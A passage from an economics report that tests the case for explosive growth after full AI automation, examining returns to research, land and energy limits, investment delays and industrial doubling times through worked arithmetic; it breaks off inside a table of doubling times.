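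Other errors could make r look too low. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position without making the economy more productive. If the best researchers enter the profession first, a 23-fold expansion will also lower average ability, whereas copying a good AI researcher would not. The Asterisk magazine article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also disputes that a shortage of good ideas explains slower productivity growth.

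Given these possibilities, 0.32 is a rough estimate for human research, and the true value could be higher or lower. But if d is close to 1, almost any positive r is enough for acceleration.

### How close d is to one

The replication argument suggests that d is 1, but inputs that can't be copied, like land, lower it. Such inputs would need a combined weight in production of almost a third to bring d down to 0.68.

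Erdil and Besiroglu write that existing evidence puts d well above this threshold, citing Basu and Fernald (1997) and Kariel and Savagar (2022). Besiroglu writes that estimates for the American economy show constant or slightly decreasing returns. With d at 0.9, growth in the 17% economy would take 14 years to reach 30%, compared with 11 years if d were 1.

Estimates for firms or industries can't settle the matter, however. A single firm that wants to double in size can buy land, electricity and materials from other parts of the economy, but the whole economy has no such outside supply. Returns could therefore be constant for each firm but lower for the economy as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu also question how well estimates from today's advanced economies apply to an economy that has run into new shortages. They expect at least some acceleration after full automation, but accept that it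 might end before growth reaches 30%.

### Does the result balance on a knife edge?

Robert Solow, one of the founders of modern growth theory, made the knife-edge objection in 1994 to models that assume exactly constant returns to capital. He argued that returns slightly above constant are as much a problem for these models as returns slightly below, because returns above constant make output infinite at a finite date. In his example, 20% more capital produces a little over 21% more output, a difference from constant returns that might be too small to detect. If people save 10% of output and the capital stock starts equal to one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. Solow concludes that it is unreasonable to count on returns being exactly constant.

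In the increasing-returns model, growth accelerates whenever r + d is greater than 1. If r is 0.32, for example, any value of d above 0.68 is enough. The Foundation for American Innovation extends its own knife-edge objection to this model and calls explosive growth a trivial consequence of such assumptions, but only steady growth requires r + d to equal exactly 1. Solow's objection is therefore more damaging to the constant-returns model.

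Even there, small departures from constant returns take decades to matter, and so do small departures from the threshold here, in either direction. For example, if two economies with an r of 0.32 both start at 17% growth, the one with a d of 0.66 will slow down and the one with a d of 0.70 will accelerate without limit. But after output has risen a thousandfold, which takes about 40 years, the first is still growing at about 15% and the second at about 19% (own arithmetic).

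The date at which Solow's output becomes infinite is just as sensitive to the starting point. In his example, capital initially grows by 10% a year. With the American capital-to-output ratio of 3.5 in 2019, capital would initially grow by about 3% a year, and output would become infinite after 700 years instead of 200 (own arithmetic). The objection therefore doesn't refute the prediction that growth accelerates, but that prediction doesn't imply a particular date for infinite output.

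Solow also warns about the idea equation. Economists often assume that each innovation raises productivity by a certain percentage, which means that more research permanently raises the growth rate. If each innovation instead adds a fixed amount, more research produces only a one-off gain. He thinks there are too few facts to choose between these assumptions, and that theorists have often picked the one that gives the result they want.

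Erdil and Besiroglu's model is less open to this criticism than the models Solow had in mind. In their notation, φ is 0 if each innovation improves technology by a fixed percentage and 1 if it adds a fixed amount. Bloom and colleagues estimate that φ is more than 3, which is more pessimistic than either case because the amount each researcher adds shrinks as technology improves. Growth still accelerates in Erdil and Besiroglu's model because research spending can rise along with output.

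### Could the returns to research fall to zero?

The Foundation for American Innovation expects r to drift towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It compares AI workers with migrant workers in Qatar, who are so plentiful that one more adds very little.

Part of this argument confuses research productivity with r. If r is constant at 0.29, research effort has to grow more than three times as fast as the economy's productivity, so output per researcher falls. The 41-fold decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a constant r. They estimate r from this decline, so it is not separate evidence that r is falling.

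The Qatar comparison has a similar problem. An extra worker adds little when machines, managers and technology stay the same, but the model expands all of these together. The comparison would fit better if something important could not grow as fast as the number of AI workers, which would mean a lower d.

Still, r could fall for other reasons, since nobody has observed research on the scale that AI workers would make possible. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this. If r dropped to 0.1 with d at 1, growth would take 28 years to rise from 17% to 30%, and 330 years to rise from 3% to 30% (own arithmetic). If r dropped to zero, growth would stop accelerating, and the constant-returns model would apply again.

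This fallback is one reason why Erdil and Besiroglu give a probability of only 1% to 10% ("very unlikely" on their scale) that disappointing research would prevent explosive growth. They argue that cheap AI workers could produce such growth on their own. Their estimate looks too low, because growth in the constant-returns model ranged from nothing to 47% depending on the price and lifetime of AI workers. If AI workers turned out to be expensive, explosive growth would depend mostly on research, and a low r would then delay it by decades or centuries.

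### From a pizzeria to the whole economy

Increasing returns in one business don't necessarily mean increasing returns for the whole economy. The Foundation for American Innovation imagines a pizzeria that invests its profits in better ways of making pizza. Eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, which many of the pizzeria's discoveries don't help make. Similarly, New York may become more productive when talented people move there, but the places they leave become less productive.

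Some newer growth models formalise the pizzeria example. As the economy grows, it makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers across them. Each product then receives no more research than before, so a larger economy does not necessarily grow faster.

This is not a serious objection to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of r, because they use productivity for the whole American economy rather than for a single successful industry. That measure already reflects discoveries that don't transfer and researchers spread over more products. Bloom and colleagues also tested whether spreading research over more products explains the aggregate figures. If it did, research productivity within individual products and firms should have stayed about constant, but it fell in nearly all of their case studies and in more than 85% of the firms.

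The foundation also quotes the economist Steven Bond-Smith, who describes the claim that a larger economy grows permanently faster as an error of aggregation. His criticism concerns the first generation of growth models with research, where φ is 0 and a larger but constant number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. In the model here, growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers is constant, and it accelerates only because output can pay for more of them.

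These replies do not prove that the aggregate estimate would still apply after full automation. An economy of AI workers might create new products much faster and spread its research more thinly. The foundation quotes Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, as saying that remarkably little work has tried to measure the strength of increasing returns from ideas.

#### Growth in a straight line

The foundation's last argument about technology draws on work by the economist Thomas Philippon. He finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In the United States, that amount has changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had widely adopted electricity. The foundation therefore expects AI to increase the yearly gain. Percentage growth would speed up, perhaps dramatically, and then slow again as the same yearly gain became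 a smaller share of a richer economy.

However, r could still be positive even if productivity rose by the same amount each year. If it did so while research effort grew 23-fold, research became harder at a rate that implies an r of about 0.26 (own arithmetic, with average productivity growth of 1.5% and λ at 1). On this reading, annual gains held steady only because research effort kept growing, and they would have increased if it had grown faster. In the foundation's view, more research would have changed little because the gains depend mainly on rare breakthroughs such as electricity.

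The two explanations are hard to tell apart using historical data, because research effort and technology have both grown fairly smoothly. Full automation would provide a much clearer test, since research effort could rise by as much in a decade or two as it did in the previous seventy years.

### Data instead of research

Increasing returns can also arise without research spending. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia of MIT model data as a by-product of work. A law firm's cases or a call centre's conversations can train AI systems, which makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. The additional production then generates more data.

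If the stock of machines is fixed, this process eventually becomes slow, and people keep doing a shrinking but persistent share of tasks. If people can invest in more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time. This result holds even if tasks are strongly complementary, additional data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly.

A simplified economy that has already automated every task shows why such weak returns can be enough (own illustration). Suppose that productivity is proportional to the stock of data raised to the power of 0.1, so that ten times as much data makes machines only 26% more productive. Each unit of output adds to both the stock of data and the stock of machines. Doubling both stocks more than doubles output, multiplying it by 2^1.1, so growth accelerates. The stock of data corresponds to A in this example, and the exponent of 0.1 to r.

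Because data last, fast depreciation of machines does not prevent this. Even if machines at first wear out too quickly to sustain growth, each year of production adds data, which eventually makes machines productive enough to cover their own replacement with output left over for expansion.

*Data-Driven Automation* makes the case for acceleration less dependent on Bloom and colleagues' estimate, but the acceleration could still be far off. The simplified economy has the same returns to scale as the earlier case with an r of 0.1, so growth would again take 330 years to rise from 3% to 30%. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that data never lose their value. Records of how people repaired petrol cars may help little once most cars are electric. If old data become obsolete quickly, the economy has to keep replacing both data and machines, and this depreciation could hold growth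 down.

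## Inputs that investment cannot expand

Investment can add machines and AI workers, but it cannot increase the size of the Earth or the sunlight that reaches it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that their claim holds even with the decreasing returns these fixed inputs cause. How soon a fixed input slows growth depends on its share of income and, even more, on how easily other inputs can replace it.

### How slowly growth fades

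The constant-returns model needs only one change, a fixed input W, such as land:

Y = B × X^d × W^(1 − d)

X is again the stock of machines and AI workers, B is a level of technology that never changes, and the owners of the fixed input receive a share 1 − d of all income. If people invest a share s of output and nothing wears out, the stock grows at the rate

s × Y / X = s × B × (W / X)^(1 − d)

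This rate falls as X grows, but only slowly, because the exponent is small. The stock has to grow about a thousandfold (2^10) to halve its growth rate if d is 0.9, but only about tenfold if d is 0.7. The table also shows how long this takes, as calculated for this report without depreciation.

| Fixed input's share of income | d | Rise in the stock before its growth rate halves | Years this takes, starting from 30% | Years output growth stays above 30%, starting from 40% |
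|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | about a millionfold | 67 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | about a thousandfold | 33 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 | tenfold | 11 | 2 |

Growth never accelerates in this model, so an economy that starts with growth below 30% never reaches that rate. Explosive growth under decreasing returns therefore requires either AI workers cheap enough to start growth above 30%, or research. Research can outweigh the fixed input as long as d stays above about 0.68, but then returns to scale are increasing once technology is included. This makes Erdil and Besiroglu's claim about decreasing returns weaker than it sounds.

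Depreciation makes the fixed input slow growth sooner. Suppose that d is 0.9 and the stock initially grows at 30% a year, net of replacement. Without depreciation, growth halves after the stock rises a thousandfold. If 5% of the stock wears out each year, growth halves after a 270-fold rise, and if 33% wears out, as with chips that last three years, it halves after a 15-fold rise (own arithmetic). In the last case, the economy has to replace a third of its stock every year whatever its output, so a small fall in output per machine removes a large part of what is left for expansion.

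Steady technical progress can keep output growing even when some inputs are fixed. Trammell and Korinek show that if productivity grows at a constant rate, output growth eventually settles at that rate divided by 1 − d, where d is the income share of inputs that investment can expand. Today those inputs are only machines and buildings, and d is about 33%, so productivity growth of 1.5% a year supports output growth of about 2.2%. With full automation and a land share of 5%, d would be 95%, and the same productivity growth would support output growth of 30% a year.

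However, this long-run rate is a poor guide to growth in the first century. If machines and AI workers initially increase by 6% a year, their growth rate takes about 140 years to reach 20% (own arithmetic).

### When nothing can replace the scarce input

The formula above has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which keeps the fixed input's share of income constant however scarce it becomes. Below 1, its price rises faster than the other inputs multiply, and its share grows. If the fixed input starts with 5% of income, and output and both inputs start at 1, the production function is

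Y = [0.95 × X^ρ + 0.05 × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because W stays at 1 and ρ is negative, output cannot exceed 0.05^(1/ρ), even with unlimited machines and AI workers. The table shows how quickly this limit takes effect (own calculations, assuming no depreciation or technical progress).

| Elasticity of substitution | Fixed input's share after X rises tenfold | Share after X rises a hundredfold | Rise in X before its growth rate halves | Highest possible output |
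|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | about a millionfold | no limit |
| 0.7 | 12% | 27% | 125-fold | about 1,100 times the start |
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% | 21-fold | 20 times |
| 0.25 | 98% | nearly 100% | fivefold | 2.7 times |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, an input that earns a small share of income today can earn most of it once the other inputs have expanded a hundredfold. A small share today therefore doesn't show that the input won't limit growth, unless there is reason to think the share will stay small.

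### What natural resources earn

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) estimates that natural resources receive less than 5% of world income (about 3% in 2019), with no trend since 1970. The estimate covers underground energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but excludes urban land, which an economy full of factories and data centres would need. Robin Hanson's 2001 model uses much more pessimistic values, with exponents on accumulable inputs that add up to only 0.77.

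Eden and Kuruc use the lack of a trend in the resource share to estimate how replaceable natural resources are. In a production function like the one above, the ratio of the resource share to the share of the other inputs is proportional to the relative quantity of resources raised to the power ρ. Since 1970, labour and capital have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If labour and capital had tripled relative to natural resources and the elasticity were 0.5, a resource share of 5% would have risen to about 14% (own arithmetic). No such rise occurred, so Eden and Kuruc infer a ρ near zero, which means an elasticity near 1.

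This inference assumes that technology improves all inputs equally. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the resource share may instead have stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to get more out of each unit of energy or land. They cite studies in which the elasticity between energy and other inputs is often far below 1 over short periods and considerably higher over longer ones.

Both explanations fit the past, but they lead to different forecasts. If the elasticity is 1, a hundredfold increase in machines does not change the resource share. If resource-saving inventions kept the share down, then to keep doing so they would have to improve about as fast as the stock of machines and AI workers grows. They improved fast enough when the world economy grew by 3% a year, but nobody knows whether they could at 30%. Eden and Kuruc study populations close to those of the past and draw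 no conclusions about much larger ones.

Trammell and Korinek nevertheless conclude that a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources with a share below 5% and an elasticity of 1 could not stop growth from accelerating if AI automated both production and research. If the elasticity were lower, growth could eventually slow despite full automation, but only after the resource share had risen substantially.

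With returns to research of 0.32, that point comes when the share reaches about 32%. If the share starts at 5%, machines and AI workers would have to increase about 170-fold to reach that point at an elasticity of 0.7, but only ninefold at 0.5 (own arithmetic). This supports Trammell and Korinek's "substantial period of accelerating growth" well for elasticities near 1, but much less for 0.5.

### Land and energy

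Erdil and Besiroglu address the question using physical quantities instead of income shares. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and they treat the remainder as room for a hundredfold expansion. They estimate that there is room for a thousandfold expansion in energy.

A hundredfold rise takes 17.6 years at 30% a year, and a thousandfold rise takes 26 (own arithmetic). Even if every unit of output needed as much land and energy as today, either limit would therefore end explosive growth within a few decades rather than prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the transition to full automation must take 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years averages 26% a year, so a 20-year transition would produce explosive growth only if growth were uneven enough to exceed 30% in some years.

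The land figure is somewhat generous, because the exact ratio is 67, not 100, and habitable land includes farms and forests. If people allowed construction on only a tenth of it, built-up land could expand less than sevenfold, a limit that 30% annual growth would reach in about seven years. But taller buildings would increase output per site, and firms could put some factories in deserts or at sea.

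#### Two figures for energy

Erdil and Besiroglu give two different estimates of human energy use as a share of the sunlight that hits the Earth. In their section on bottlenecks, they estimate that people use 4 × 10^13 watts and that 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight hit the Earth, which makes the share about 0.09%. In their section on physical limits, they put the share at 0.01% and say this leaves room for growth by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

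The first estimate repeats an error in its source. NASA's *The Balance of Power in the Earth-Sun System* (2015) gives an average of 342 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface and a total of 4.4 × 10^16 watts. But at 342 watts per square meter, the total for the whole surface is about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. The lower total comes from multiplying 342 by the area of the Earth's disc as seen from the Sun, which is only a quarter of the surface area (own arithmetic). BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)* gives 1.75 × 10^17 watts, and NASA Earth Observatory's figure of 1,360 watts per square meter for an area facing the Sun leads to about the same total.

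The figure for energy use also looks too high. Trammell and Korinek write that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. UNLV's teaching page *Earth's energy budget* puts sunlight at the ground at about 170 watts per square meter. These figures imply that people use at most about 1.7 × 10^13 watts, less than half Erdil and Besiroglu's number. Total sunlight is then about 10,000 times human energy use, which agrees with their second estimate (own arithmetic). Both errors made the room for growth look smaller than it is, so correcting them helps their case.

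According to UNLV, people can in practice harvest only 10% to 20% of the sunlight that reaches the ground. At 15%, solar panels on all habitable land would supply about 150 times today's energy use but leave no space for cities or farms (own arithmetic). Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the land and energy limits separately, which obscures the fact that they are partly the same limit.

Nuclear power would need much less land, but its heat would add to the heat from the Sun. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, according to BioNumbers. A hundredfold rise in energy use from nuclear sources would add 1.4% to that and warm the planet by very roughly 1°C, while a thousandfold rise would warm it by about 9°C (own arithmetic from the balance of incoming and outgoing heat). A hundredfold economic expansion is therefore much easier to defend than a thousandfold one, unless output per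 unit of energy rises.

Minerals are less likely to be the main limit. Trammell and Korinek note that rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people can keep extracting them as long as they have enough energy. Eden and Kuruc add that people can reuse minerals such as lithium. Fossil fuels will run out, but other energy sources can replace them, perhaps at a higher cost.

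#### The limits of computing

The limits on computation would in principle allow far more AI workers than Earth could supply with land and energy for their physical surroundings. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physical laws permit about 10^40 FLOP a year on Earth. If each AI worker needs 10^23 FLOP a year, that is enough for 10^17 workers, about ten million times the human population. If each also needed as much energy as a person uses today, the number of AI workers could reach only 1,000 to 10,000 times the human population.

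They consider it very unlikely (1% to 10%) that fundamental physics blocks explosive growth this century. That is a reasonable judgement about physics, but engineering and climate limits could stop growth much earlier.

### A 40% chance of a new bottleneck

Growth may also face limits besides land and energy that no one has identified yet. To account for these, Erdil and Besiroglu use history alone, an approach often called an outside view, to estimate how likely it is that another bottleneck appears before growth becomes explosive. World growth has accelerated by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, since farming began. It then met one bottleneck, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. Explosive growth requires acceleration by one more order of magnitude.

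Their formula comes from Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, who adapt a classic method for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If an event has happened S times over a period T, the chance that it does not happen during a further period t is (1 + t/T)^(−S). Here, orders of magnitude of acceleration take the place of time, so S is 1, T is 1.5 and t is 1:

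1 − 1 / (1 + 1/1.5) = 0.40

One past event is very little evidence, and the result depends on how one counts it. Sevilla and Erdil recommend raising the exponent by one if the observer fixed the period in advance, which would give 64% (own arithmetic). The lower figure is defensible because the period here is defined to end at the bottleneck rather than fixed in advance. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that the rule overstates the chance of an event when data are scarce and there are other reasons to expect a long wait.

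Erdil and Besiroglu lower the 40% because they think that returns to accumulable inputs are well above the threshold for acceleration, and that a rapid build-up of AI workers could produce explosive growth for some time even if a bottleneck later ended it. They also consider whether physical capital could be the bottleneck, since power plants and factories take time to build, but do not find this decisive. They conclude that such bottlenecks are unlikely to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10% to 33%.

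The estimates of returns come from an economy with cheap natural resources, and AI workers may not be cheap, so a probability near the top of their range, or somewhat above it, seems easier to justify than one near the bottom. This probability covers only bottlenecks that arrive before growth reaches 30%. If an economy growing at 30% a year needed energy in proportion to its output, within about 35 years it would be using energy as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth (own arithmetic).

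## Delays between investment and productive capacity

Savings raise output only after they have been turned into working machines. An AI worker needs a data centre, a power supply and chips, and the plants that make the chips also take time to build. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu add such delays to the constant-returns economy that would grow at 30% a year without them, and report "only a minor reduction in the predicted growth rate".

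### Two ways to model the delay

In the appendix, the investment that becomes productive each year is a moving average of past saving. Some of the money saved today adds to capacity almost immediately, some only after many years, and the average wait is T years. With AI workers and machines combined into a single stock of capital, K, the model is

Y = v × K

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = (s × Y − I) / T

Here v is yearly output per dollar of capital, s is the saving rate, and I is the investment that becomes productive this year. Without a delay, the economy would grow at a rate of s × v. Deriving the growth rate with a delay takes four steps.

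1. In the long run K, I and Y all grow at the same rate, g. The second equation then gives I = g × K.
2. The third equation becomes g × I = (s × v × K − I) / T.
3. Replacing I with g × K and dividing by K gives g + T × g² = s × v.
4. The positive solution is g = (√(1 + 4 × s × v × T) − 1) / (2 × T).

Step 3 is equivalent to g = s × v / (1 + g × T), which shows why a delay reduces growth more in a fast-growing economy. This year's new capacity comes from earlier saving, and the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was at the time of that saving relative to its current size.

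A stricter assumption is that every dollar becomes productive exactly T years after someone invests it. *Time-to-build* is the economists' name for such lags. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, describes both approaches, the fixed lag and the smoother dependence on the whole history of investment. With a fixed lag, new capacity depends on output T years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−g × T), so

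g = s × v × e^(−g × T)

The table applies both formulas to an economy that would grow at 30% without delay. The last two columns show how fast an economy would have to grow without delay to still grow at 30% with delay (own calculations).

| Average delay | Growth, moving average | Growth, fixed lag | Undelayed rate needed, moving average | Undelayed rate needed, fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
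| 1 year | 24% | 24% | 39% | 40% |
| 2 years | 21% | 20% | 48% | 55% |
| 3.3 years | 18.5% | 17% | 60% | 82% |
| 5 years | 16.5% | 14.5% | 75% | 134% |
| 10 years | 13% | 10.5% | 120% | 603% |

With the moving average, the growth rate without delay would need to be 0.3 + 0.09 × T, where T is the average delay in years, so a three-year delay requires 57%. For any given average delay, a fixed lag slows growth the most, because no investment becomes productive sooner than the average.

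Real projects probably fall between these two cases. *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) replaces the single average lag in an older business-cycle model with a spread of completion times. To keep the equations simple, it uses the linear chain trick, which in effect splits the delay into successive stages. If investment passes through three equal stages that together take 3.3 years on average, growth is 17.6%, between the two values in the table (own arithmetic). So for delays of up to about three years, the average delay affects growth much more than how completion times are spread around it.

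### Can the delay be "safely ignored"?

Erdil and Besiroglu think the average delay is most likely a few years. Their worked example corresponds to a delay of 3.3 years in the base case, which reduces growth to about 62% of its undelayed rate. They conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored" because the uncertainty about v and s is larger. However, they suggest choosing other parameters a bit more conservatively.

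That is reasonable if the question is whether growth would be much faster than today, since even a ten-year delay leaves it above 10%. It is not reasonable for the 30% threshold, because the base case only just reaches it. Any average delay longer than about half a year pushes the base case below 30%, even after allowing for the difference between continuous and yearly growth rates (own arithmetic). The comparison with other uncertainties is also a weak justification, because v could be higher or lower than estimated, whereas a delay can only reduce growth.

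In the appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu also appear to invert v, the output per dollar of capital. They take it to be 2/3 a year and infer that delays matter only if they are much longer than 18 months, but in their own base case it is about 1.5 a year. A value of 2/3 would give undelayed growth of only 13%. With v at 1.5, the same rule of thumb gives a threshold of eight months, and the few years' delay they consider likely is much longer than that.

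According to the paper's main text, delays would block explosive growth only if investment adjusted significantly more slowly than the economy grows. But in the paper's worked example, growth falls to 18.5% even though investment adjusts at exactly the rate at which the economy would grow without delays.

Cheaper AI workers or higher saving could offset the delay's effect on growth. With a three-year delay, 30% growth requires an AI worker to cost about $6,000 instead of $15,000, or people to save 38% of output instead of 20%. If hardware prices keep halving every 2.5 years, the cost of an AI worker would fall that far in a little over three years (own arithmetic). The delay would therefore postpone explosive growth in a borderline economy, provided computing keeps getting cheaper.

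Delays also make growth much lower in the more realistic cases from the constant-returns model. When AI workers cost $4,500 each and last three years, growth is 47% without delay, 31% with an average delay of one year and 21% with an average delay of three years. When they cost $10,300, a three-year delay reduces growth from 17% to 9% (own arithmetic, with the same delay for AI workers and machines).

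Delay also slows the initial rise in growth. Suppose the base-case economy is growing at 3% when AI workers become available, and the average delay is 3.3 years. Growth would reach about 10% after one year, 16% after three and 18% after five, then level off just above 18% (own arithmetic). In the moving-average model, growth has no early burst that could briefly count as explosive.

### How long does a dollar wait?

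T is the time between spending a dollar and using the capacity it pays for. This can be much shorter than the construction time. If a power station takes five years to build and the company spends evenly throughout, T averages two and a half years.

*Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth* (Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues, 2016) calculates how the timing of spending affects growth in an AK model. The comparison economy grows at 3% a year without delay. With five-year projects, growth falls to 2.8% if most of the spending comes near the end, 2.4% if it is spread evenly and 2.0% if it all comes at the start. Applying the same three patterns to Erdil and Besiroglu's base case gives growth of about 25%, 19% and 14.5% (own calculation).

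Evidence is mixed on which pattern is typical. Bambi and colleagues cite one estimate that firms spend 70% of a year-long project's budget in the first six months, and other studies in which planning costs almost nothing and most of the money goes into construction. They also cite a study of house building in Kuwait, where planning took 8.3 months on average and construction took 18.2 months instead of the expected 9.4. If the builders spent evenly during construction, the average delay between spending and completion was about nine months, which would lower growth in the base case to 25% (own arithmetic). Power stations and chip plants probably take longer to build than houses, so nine months is likely a low estimate for them.

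Different kinds of capital also have different delays. If companies can add AI workers within a year on average but other capital takes five years, base-case growth is 21% (own arithmetic). This is about the same as with a two-year delay for all capital, because AI workers receive 70% of investment in this model.

#### Waves of construction

A fixed lag can make growth uneven, because a burst of investment becomes a burst of capacity several years later, and the extra output then funds another burst of investment. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, proves that an AK economy with such a lag has a single steady growth path and approaches it in waves. These waves would probably not lift growth above 30% for long, because in the base case with a lag of 3.3 years they shrink by almost half each year relative to the trend (own arithmetic).

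#### Delay weakens the reason to save

A delay also reduces the high returns that encouraged people to save more in the constant-returns model. *Optimal policy and consumption smoothing effects in the time-to-build AK model* (Bambi, Fabbri and Gozzi, 2009) examines how the time needed to build capital affects the maximum rate at which capital can reproduce itself. In the 2016 model, this maximum rate replaces the interest rate in the standard saving equation.

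Delays slow growth considerably when capital is very productive. If people reinvested everything, the base-case economy would grow at 151% a year without a delay, but only 56% with an average delay of three years and 42% with a fixed lag of three years. Without a delay, people with an impatience of 3% a year and a moderate preference for steady consumption (an η of 2) would save enough for 74% growth. With the average delay, they would save enough for only 27%, or 20% if the lag is fixed (own arithmetic). People with a weaker preference for steady consumption (an η of 1) would still choose growth above 30% with either kind of delay. So a three-year delay does not rule out explosive growth when people choose how much to save, but it makes the outcome depend on their preferences.

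### When building faster costs more

Erdil and Besiroglu use "investment delays" and "adjustment costs" almost interchangeably. An adjustment cost is the extra expense of expanding quickly, such as overtime pay or higher prices for scarce equipment. This money never becomes capital, whereas delayed investment eventually does in full.

The two can nevertheless have the same effect on growth. In a common formulation, the extra cost per dollar of existing capital rises with the square of the growth rate. If people save s × v for every dollar of capital, then

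s × v = g + (b / 2) × g²

where b measures how steeply the cost rises. This is the equation from the moving-average model with b / 2 in place of T (own derivation). An economy that grows at 30% with a b of 6 has to save 57 cents a year for every dollar of capital, of which 27 cents pay for speed. That is exactly what a three-year delay requires.

Such costs would be hard to avoid early on. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers once AI can do human work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) predicts that prices of physical goods would rise at first and that factories might even hire more people during the boom. Higher prices would encourage firms to use idle factories and expand the supply of machine tools, so b would probably fall over time. Estimates from ordinary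 years may be a poor guide because firms have never all tried to expand this fast at once.

### Delays with increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu test delays only with constant returns. The model needs one change to cover increasing returns: Y = v × K^h, where K now includes technology and h is greater than 1.

With a moving average, output still becomes infinite at a finite date, though later than it would without the delay. Some of each dollar invested becomes productive almost immediately, so there is no minimum time between investing output and getting more output from it.

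A fixed lag does prevent K from becoming infinite in finite time. If the lag is three years, everything added to K during the next three years depends on output from the last three, which is finite. K is therefore finite at the end of that period, and the same argument applies to every later period. The growth rate still rises without limit, and when h is 1.32 it eventually increases by about a third every three years (own derivation).

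A delay does not change the condition for acceleration, r + d above 1, but it considerably changes how long growth takes to reach 30%. The table uses r = 0.32, d = 1 and a three-year delay that applies to both research and machines (own calculations, rounded).

| Undelayed growth rate at the start | Years to 30%, no delay | Years to 30%, moving average | Years to 30%, fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
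| 17% | 11 | 25 | 31 |
| 3% | 124 | 155 | – |

In the first row, the delay more than doubles the wait, partly because it also lowers initial growth from 17% to about 12%. With the moving average, output becomes infinite after about 48 years instead of 24. In the second row, the delay adds only a quarter to the wait, because it has little effect while growth is slow.

Increasing returns therefore make the claim about delays more robust in one respect, since growth eventually passes 30% whatever the delay. But explosive growth that would have arrived in a decade may take a generation instead, which gives other limits more time to take effect.

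### How fast could an industrial base double?

The models above reduce the economy to one or two kinds of capital. Binder instead uses American input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it produces all its own inputs, which here include robot workers.

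Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output roughly every year. With construction lags included, it still doubles in well under two years. If it reinvests only half of its output, it doubles every 20 months, which is 52% growth a year. All of these doubling times are well below the 2.6-year maximum for explosive growth.

Binder's calculation is valuable because it depends much less on the price of an AI worker than Erdil and Besiroglu's does. A tenfold price rise divides growth by five in their model, but a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes Binder's result, because robots and chips make up only a small fraction of output. Most investment goes into the factories, machinery and energy supply that the robots work with. Binder's model also drops the base case's generous assumption that extra labour can replace missing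 machines.

Binder's high growth rates depend more on reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of output. If that continued after automation, scaling down the 20-month result in proportion would give growth of about 18% a year. This is my own rough estimate, since consumer services need different equipment from factories. Binder expects much higher reinvestment because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind their competitors. That may be true of some countries, but explosive growth refers to growth in world output.

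Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP. He does not convert one into the other because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean anything. Gross world product could grow more slowly than the output of steel and robots if people spent most of their income on things that remained scarce.

He also assumes, cautiously, that there is no new technology and that production methods are still those designed for human workers. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with him, also explains why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every year or two, a factory that is ready in six months and lasts five years may be a better investment than one that takes three years and lasts thirty. Firms would then choose shorter delays, whereas T is constant in the models above.

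#### Starting from today's factories

The first doublings would be slower. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, an average growth rate of about 19% a year over the first four years and 26% over all six (own arithmetic). If each unit of output needed a fixed amount of electricity, growth would not become explosive until the second doubling.

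Robots start from a much smaller base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production is doubling every six months, but Epoch AI warns that this trend comes from a tiny and unusual base. Robotic arm production, a more mature industry, doubles only every eight years.

Converting car factories could speed up robot production. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, these factories make about 90 million cars a year and might be able to produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots if converted. Humanoid production would reach 100 million a year in about six years at its current doubling time, or in more than ten years at the ten-month doubling time of four-legged robots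 (own arithmetic).

The table converts these and other doubling times into yearly growth rates (own calculations). The first five rows are observed trends, and the rest are estimates for an economy that is automating or fully automated.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly production of robotic arms | 8 years | 9% | Epoch AI |
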